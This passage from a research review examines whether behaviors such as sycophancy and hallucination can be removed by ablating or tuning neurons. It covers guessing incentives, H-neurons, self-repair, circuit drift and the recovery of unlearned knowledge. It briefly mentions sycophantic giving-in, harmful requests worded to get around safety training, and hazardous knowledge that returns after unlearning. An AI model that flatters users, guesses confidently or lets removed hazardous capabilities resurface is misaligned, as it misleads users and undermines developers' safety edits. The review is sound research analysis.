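In fine-tuning, the choice of training examples seems to matter more than the choice of weights. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B only on objections, then gave it the biography tests. Pinpoint tuning and full fine-tuning both made the model far better at standing by its answers, but each lowered its average rate of agreement with the user's view only from 83% to 81%. O'Brien and colleagues' weak results for pinpoint tuning fit this pattern, because they also trained the pinpoint-tuned model on objections and tested it on stated views. When Mytsyk and colleagues trained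 32 heads on stated opinions, the model learned to resist those opinions, at least with the same prompt. They didn't test whether the model also resisted objections, and no study seems to have compared ablation, pinpoint tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on both behaviors in the same model.

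## Can hallucination be removed by suppressing the neurons that predict it?

A small set of neurons can predict fairly well whether a model's answer is false, but switching those neurons off has hardly changed how often models answer wrongly. Models guess because pretraining rewards them for giving a likely answer when they don't have the right one. Getting models to answer "I don't know" prevents far more false answers than switching off the neurons does, but it also prevents some correct ones.

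### Why pretraining rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Models also repeat false claims that people often write, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make things up even if its training text contained no errors.

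Their argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a set of plausible statements, and call the valid ones $V$ and the errors $E$. Then build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $m$ is the share of items the model gets wrong, its error rate when it writes is at least

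$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

When the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it will sometimes write the error. The factor of 2 comes from each error making up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. When the model rejects a valid statement, it has usually spread its probability thinly over many statements it can't tell apart, most of which are errors.

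The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because $\delta$ equals the rate at which the loss would change if the model scaled the probabilities of all those statements up or down together. If $\delta$ is well above zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss.

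Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.73%.

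How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text lacks. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday isn't in the sample at all. For a sample of $N$ statements, where $s$ is the share that appear once, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

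$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

With a billion birthday statements and $s$ at 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million statements, that lower bound falls to about 8%, so the rule that a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once needs a large sample. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that each can be written in only one way.

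A base model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict its training text badly. When an obituary begins to give a date of birth, a date follows. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.9 nats there. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. Guessing is therefore a pretraining-adaptive behavior. A model that had learned the right date would have an even lower loss, so pretraining doesn't reward the false date itself. The harm comes when a chatbot picks one of these dates and presents it as a fact.

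Some hallucinations have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It reads tokens rather than letters, and the related reasoning model R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out. Invented references are harder to explain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that models often make up references even though most publications are mentioned in several places, so few should appear only once. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. That is plausible, but the result about facts seen once doesn't cover this explanation.

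### Why guessing survives post-training

The bound applies only to well-calibrated models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce hallucination, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the theory, notes that doing so makes models less well calibrated.

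Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to the way people grade models. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

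They propose to tell the model a confidence threshold $t$ and take off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% likely to be right.

The later paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

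The incentive is clear, but we don't know how much it matters in practice. A survey of benchmarks can't measure how much hallucination would disappear if the grading changed. That would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules.

### Finding the neurons

If pretraining creates the habit of guessing, particular neurons may be responsible for it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for them in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model general knowledge questions from TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer.

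They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the combined output of all the neurons in the layer and $h_j$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. For every response, they averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name, and separately over the remaining tokens.

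Finally, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens of false answers. It gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted contributions. The training penalized the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. H-neurons made up no more than 0.035% of the neurons in any model, and only 0.001% in some.

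On new TriviaQA questions, where guessing would be right half the time, classifiers based on H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time. Classifiers based on the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time. The H-neuron classifiers did slightly worse on biomedical questions, at 66% to 76%. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name, their accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama-3.3-70B to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

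### Turning the neurons up and down

To see what H-neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They tested whether this changed how readily a model goes along with four things it ought to resist:

- a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- false information in the prompt, for example about Marie Curie
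- a user who doubts a correct answer and asks, "Are you sure?"
- a harmful request, worded to get around the model's safety training.

Turning the neurons up generally made the models more compliant on all four tests, and turning them down made them less so. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. These figures appear to be percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, in which case switching the neurons off lowers compliance by only two or three points on average. Compliance did not always rise steadily with the factor. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, gave in to doubt more often at first and then less often as the factor increased.

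Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons carry a general tendency toward "over-compliance", and that a model makes up an answer because the user expects one. This would link hallucination to sycophancy, but the evidence is weak. They mention no control that scaled random neurons on these tests, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any way. They selected the neurons to predict false answers to ordinary factual questions, but none of the four tests measures those. On the second test, a lower score counts as an improvement, although users often want a model to trust a document they supply.

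The researchers don't claim they can remove hallucination. They write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control it, because developers also need the model to stay helpful.

### Where the neurons come from

Gao and colleagues used two tests to find out when H-neurons arise. In one, they applied the classifiers they had trained on the finished models, unchanged, to the base models. To get short answers from the base models, they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and cut the output off at the first line break. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored well above 0.5 for every base model on three sets of questions, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

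In the other test, they compared each neuron's input and output weights before and after post-training and ranked all the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least), so an average neuron would rank at 0.5. H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so post-training had changed them less than most.

The first test is good evidence that the signal exists by the end of pretraining, but not that the neurons cause guessing in the base model. They might respond to something that often accompanies a wrong answer, such as an unfamiliar name. The second test is weaker evidence, because a neuron can behave differently even if its own weights hardly change, as GPT-2's toxic neurons did after preference training.

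### Many neurons carry the same signal

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The study kept a question only if all ten of the model's answers were right or all ten were wrong, and found between two and nine H-neurons per model and dataset. These neurons still predicted hallucination, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of questions from web searches.

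However, across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 H-neurons in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. A penalty of this kind is known to make the choice between correlated neurons almost arbitrary. If two neurons carry the same information, the classifier can keep one and drop the other with little loss, and small differences in the data determine which one stays.

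Further checks supported this. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of them. When they switched to a penalty that spreads weight among similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original H-neurons were among the top choices.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found even more redundancy in four models that answered medical questions. Choosing the best neurons helped only when the classifier used fewer than about 50. With 500 random neurons from one layer, AUROC was 0.76 to 0.86, almost the same as with selected neurons.

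The reported figures probably overstate how well the signal works, because they pool four datasets with very different error rates. A classifier can do well on the pool partly by recognizing which dataset a question comes from. For the medical model Meditron, the pooled AUROC was 0.80, but within the two sets of exam questions it was only 0.61 and 0.58. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was at least 0.79 within every dataset.

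Redundancy matters for removal. If hundreds of neurons carry much the same signal, switching off nine of them leaves the rest in place.

### What suppression does to answers

Cavus and colleagues switched off the H-neurons and measured how many questions the models answered correctly. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | No change | H-neurons off | Random neurons |
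| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| Medical Gemma, biomedical | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 |

They conclude that suppressing H-neurons has a causal effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472 is statistically significant, but their test compares suppression with leaving the model alone, not with suppressing random neurons. If, as it seems, the last column gives accuracy with random neurons suppressed, then suppressing random neurons also lowered TriviaQA accuracy, by 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for the H-neurons. On the biomedical questions, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as suppressing H-neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

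Even a clear causal effect would not mean that suppressing these neurons removes hallucination. Suppressing them lowered accuracy, so at least some of them were helping the model give correct answers. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model made fewer false statements. Researchers would have to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately to find out.

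Switching off neurons can't give a model a fact it never learned, such as someone's birthday. At best, the model will say it doesn't know, and it will do that only if the neurons were suppressing a refusal it would otherwise have given.

Suppressing the neurons that Gao and colleagues selected may have done less damage. They set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the chosen neurons switched off, which favored neurons the model could do without, whereas Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty. Neither team reports testing whether suppression harms general abilities such as math or coding.

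Two other attempts found almost no effect. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched off H-neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance. Tripling the neurons' activations changed the rate by even less. Vaddi and Vaddi used a simplified measure of each neuron's contribution, so this was not an exact replication.

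Vankadaru and colleagues raised or lowered the activations of selected neurons in the layer where detection worked best. This changed the models' output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. They also steered along the average difference between correct and false answers. None of 16 comparisons across models and datasets showed a significant advantage over the controls, and stronger steering didn't help. Some of the comparisons included fewer than 50 false answers, too few to detect a modest effect, but the result was the same on the larger datasets.

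Both teams counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks included judging the tone of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a mistake has little to do with inventing facts. That may also explain why their classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on to 0.56 on others. But Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA classifier scored 0.87 on biomedical questions. The signal seems to carry over from one kind of factual question to another, but not to every kind of error.

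### Saying "I don't know" instead

A signal that can't be used to suppress hallucination can still be used to flag answers that may be wrong. Vankadaru and colleagues report how many of the answers their classifier flags are wrong, so we can calculate what would happen if a model withheld every flagged answer. Llama-3.1-8B got 21% of the questions wrong. If the classifier were set to catch half of those errors, wrong answers would fall to about 10% of all questions, and correct answers would fall from 79% to 72%. If it were set to catch 90% of the errors, wrong answers would fall to 2% and correct answers to 53%.

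Kalai and colleagues tested a method that needs no access to a model's neurons. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They ran it on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The error rates are the difference between the two figures they report, which are accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate.

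| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the false answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate by 30, a tradeoff most users would probably accept. The tradeoff was worse for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy fell by 10 points and error rate by 19. The check also takes three calls to the model per question instead of one. It can't catch a false answer that the model gives consistently, which is the kind of error Gao and colleagues used to find H-neurons.

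Telling the models how errors are scored also changed their behavior. When told that an error would lose as many points as a correct answer gained, GPT-5 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess every time raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding answers that were often right. The models can evidently adjust how much they guess, but not enough. With penalties of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

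Developers can build the same rule into training. In reinforcement learning, they could set the reward at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a negative number for an error, so the model would score higher by abstaining whenever its chance of being right was too low. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests how far a finished model's habits can shift toward abstaining, but the two differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention. However, Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

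The four neuron studies' results can't be compared directly with those of Kalai and colleagues, because none of the four trained a model to abstain and Kalai and colleagues didn't edit any neurons. The studies also used different models and questions, and Cavus and colleagues' accuracy figures don't separate false answers from refusals. A fair comparison could start with two copies of Gemma 3 4B, suppress the H-neurons in one, train the other with a penalty for errors, and count each copy's right answers, wrong answers and refusals on the same questions.

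## Do removed behaviors come back, and does their origin matter?

A behavior that seems gone right after an edit can come back. Other parts of the model may compensate for an ablated part, the mechanism may shift during later training, or a little more training may restore what fine-tuning had only suppressed. A behavior's origin also seems to matter. In the one direct comparison, models recovered most of what they had learned in pretraining, while two of three removal methods removed nearly everything added by fine-tuning. But all three methods relied on training, so the comparison doesn't show whether ablation would last longer.

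### When other parts make up for an ablation

A layer in a model can raise a token's score directly, or indirectly by passing information to later layers. Ablating the layer removes both effects, so the score should fall by at least the size of the direct effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that it usually fell by less.

When one layer of a language model is disabled, later layers can partly make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In one experiment, researchers gave a model with seven billion weights 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 did more to raise the answer's score. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it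 less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

Self-repair happens at once, so a test right after the edit will reflect it, but only for the inputs in the test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on up to a million tokens of ordinary pretraining text, ablating one attention head at a time. They define

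$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's score. An ablation that suppresses a behavior on a hundred test prompts may therefore suppress it much less on others.

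Some of this recovery happens without backup parts. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges the remaining contributions that favor the right token. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. In other cases, neurons that had been counteracting the head had less effect once it was removed.

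It is unclear why training would reward self-repair, because nobody ablates a model's parts during pretraining. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break a part by accident, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda think that at least some self-repair is a by-product, and two newer papers support this view. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that the opposing parts are already active in the intact model, so ablation only removes what they were opposing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it comes from pretraining.

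True backups exist but are easy to miss. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads for a task that involves repeating the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time hardly distinguished these eight from the rest, scoring 0.60 where guessing scores 0.5. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, the backup response kept growing as the first ten heads in one group were removed one by one.

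All these experiments looked at abilities that models acquire in pretraining, and none compared ablation with fine-tuning. Their one hint about origin is Rushing and Nanda's remark that induction heads, which do the copying that pretraining strongly rewards, don't seem to have backups. That fits the idea that steady reward builds a dedicated mechanism, but it is only an informal observation about one kind of head.

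### Circuits that move

Later training can also bring in parts that an ablation never touched. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing the right pronoun, and searched for each task's circuit again and again along the way. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in importance over all connections $e$:

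$$\text{distance} = \sum_e \left| I_e^{\text{before}} - I_e^{\text{after}} \right| .$$

Here $I_e$ is how much the model's output changes when researchers disrupt connection $e$. Attention components changed much more than neuron layers. Circuits generally changed less for tasks the model had mastered, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even though the model was over 85% accurate before fine-tuning.

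Some of this movement is probably noise. Chen and colleagues searched for the same circuit twice, using different samples of the same data, and the two rankings of connections matched only moderately. On two tasks that rely heavily on attention, the rankings correlated at about 0.6 to 0.66 for attention parts and 0.76 to 0.85 for neuron layers. The parts that seemed to move most were also the hardest to locate reliably.

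Other studies found more continuity. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a route-planning model that kept its core computation after fine-tuning. The two sets of results are compatible if old parts keep working while new ones join them, as in Prakash and colleagues' arithmetic models. Ablation could still fail in that case, because the new parts could restore the behavior. None of these studies tested this directly by ablating a circuit and then continuing training.

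Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing the circuit helps in unlearning, which means training a model to lose some knowledge or skill. They compared training all the model's parts, only those in the circuit, and an equal number chosen at random. The targets were a set of biology facts and the skill of completing a repeated pattern. The table shows how often the model then failed on the target, and its accuracy on unrelated science questions.

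| Target | Parts trained | Failure on target | Accuracy on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology facts | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology facts | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology facts | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated patterns | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated patterns | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Repeated patterns | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Training the circuit rather than random parts raised the failure rate by two points for facts and by 0.3 points for patterns. Most of the improvement over training everything came from training fewer parts. The researchers attribute the small advantage on facts to the neuron layers, where circuits move less. The models had learned both the facts and the patterns in pretraining, and the scores don't measure how long the removal would last.

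### The case for drift back toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects of fine-tuning are fragile because models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. If they are right, a behavior that pretraining rewarded should keep coming back after developers train it away.

In their argument, a language model is a way of compressing text. Storing a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. A model of limited size can't fit everything perfectly, and it saves the most space overall by fitting the largest dataset best. Pretraining text is far larger than the alignment data that developers use to make a model helpful and safe.

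Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Now add a small third dataset, and let $l$ be its size relative to the alignment data. If $\gamma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{align}}$ measure how well the model compresses the first two, Ji and colleagues derive

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right).$$

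The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little extra training would change the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

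The theorem is weaker support than it looks. It describes a model that fits all three datasets together, but developers normally fine-tune a model without showing it the pretraining text again, so nothing in the new training directly rewards it for keeping the old fit. The proof also assumes that all the datasets follow the same simple distribution, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. The direction of the change is also unclear, because a higher $\gamma$ means better compression by the paper's definition, but the text treats a higher value as worse. The derivation is therefore better evidence about the ratio between the two changes than about whether alignment gets lost.

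The argument depends more on the experiments. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones (backward). The backward direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.227 against 0.323). They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. However, the two directions used different training text, and an earlier checkpoint's answers may just be easier to predict.

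In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive but ended up more negative than the others. Their positivity scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off. A version with safe and unsafe answers gave similar results. They interpret the rapid fall as a return toward the pretrained model, and the leveling off as a sign that the model had nearly reached it.

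A return to pretraining doesn't fully explain this pattern. If all the models were returning to the same starting point, they should have ended up with similar scores, but their ranking reversed. Perhaps a model with more practice at writing reviews also learns the opposite tone faster. The pattern also appeared when negative reviews came first and positive ones second. Pretraining text contains both kinds of review, so a pull toward the middle could explain both results, but so could a tendency for the most recent training to dominate.

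The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, scores fell faster at first in the larger models and then leveled off more. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend as pretraining increased from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. If elasticity is the cause, fine-tuning will suppress behaviors less durably as developers build larger models and train them on more text. But larger and longer-trained models may need fewer examples to learn anything new, which would produce the same curves.

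Training on unrelated material is a better test of drift because it doesn't push the model in either direction. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this test, and the model without midtraining lost more of its good behavior. This result and the finding that preference training bypasses toxic components both support Ji and colleagues' general idea. But Ji and colleagues never taught the same behavior at two different stages, and they didn't try ablation.

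### Hidden or removed

When a model quickly relearns something, it may have had the information all along, or the new examples may have taught it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished these cases by making a model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on some of them, and testing it on the others. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If the model had lost the dates, relearning some of them wouldn't help with the rest.

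They measured the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}},$$

with both accuracies on the facts left out of the retraining. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three sets of facts came from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. For the fourth, the researchers invented people with random birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

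They tested three unlearning methods. The first raises the loss on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. The second, RMU, disturbs the model's internal vectors when those facts come up. The third trains the model on wrong answers. In the main tests, they set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Much of what the model knew about dates came back even when RMU was strong enough to ruin its performance on other material. For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with two of the methods. A model with no trace of the facts would still have a recovery rate of at least 25% from guessing among four options, so those two methods came close to removing the birthdays completely.

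Retraining can bring back facts from fine-tuning that are still hidden in the model, at least in an artificial case. In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which guaranteed that the first half still held the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

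This is the best evidence that origin affects durability, but it doesn't isolate the training stage. Pretraining data describes a famous event many times in many different wordings, whereas the model learned each random birthday from a narrow set of examples. The number and variety of examples could matter more than when the model saw them. A fairer test would match both across the two stages. Facts may also behave differently from habits such as sycophancy, and Deeb and Roger didn't ablate anything.

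Edits made only while the model runs may have a similar weakness. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that these methods preserve the model's general ability but may suppress its output without changing the underlying representation.

### Training a fresh model

A model can retain a skill after unlearning even when tests of its outputs show no sign of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

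A third model started from random weights and learned to match the same predictions. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A model's starting weights evidently strongly affect how fast it relearns, even when training produces the same behavior.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a removal method. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning, then trained a fresh model to imitate the result (distillation). The fresh model kept the English but was much slower to relearn Korean, in some cases nearly as slow as a model that had never seen any. The method also worked for a model that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, though less well when the original unlearning had been poor.

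Unlike the original pretraining, distillation never rewards the new model for the unwanted behavior. Filtering the pretraining text also removes that reward, but developers must identify all the text that teaches the behavior. With distillation, they need to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

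$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

$\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. The damaged model is then repaired by training it to imitate the suppressed one. A higher $\alpha$ made the removal more durable but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the removal lasted about as well as retraining on filtered text and took 60% to 80% as much compute.

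Unlike circuit-level removal, this method damages every part of the model and rebuilds only the wanted behavior, so nobody has to find the circuit or its backups. It can considerably weaken other abilities, though. On Gemma-2-2B, which Google had already pretrained, the method made hazardous knowledge slower to return but lowered scores on a general exam by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model on too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its pretraining. They removed only things that models had learned in pretraining, and they didn't compare their method with ablating a circuit.
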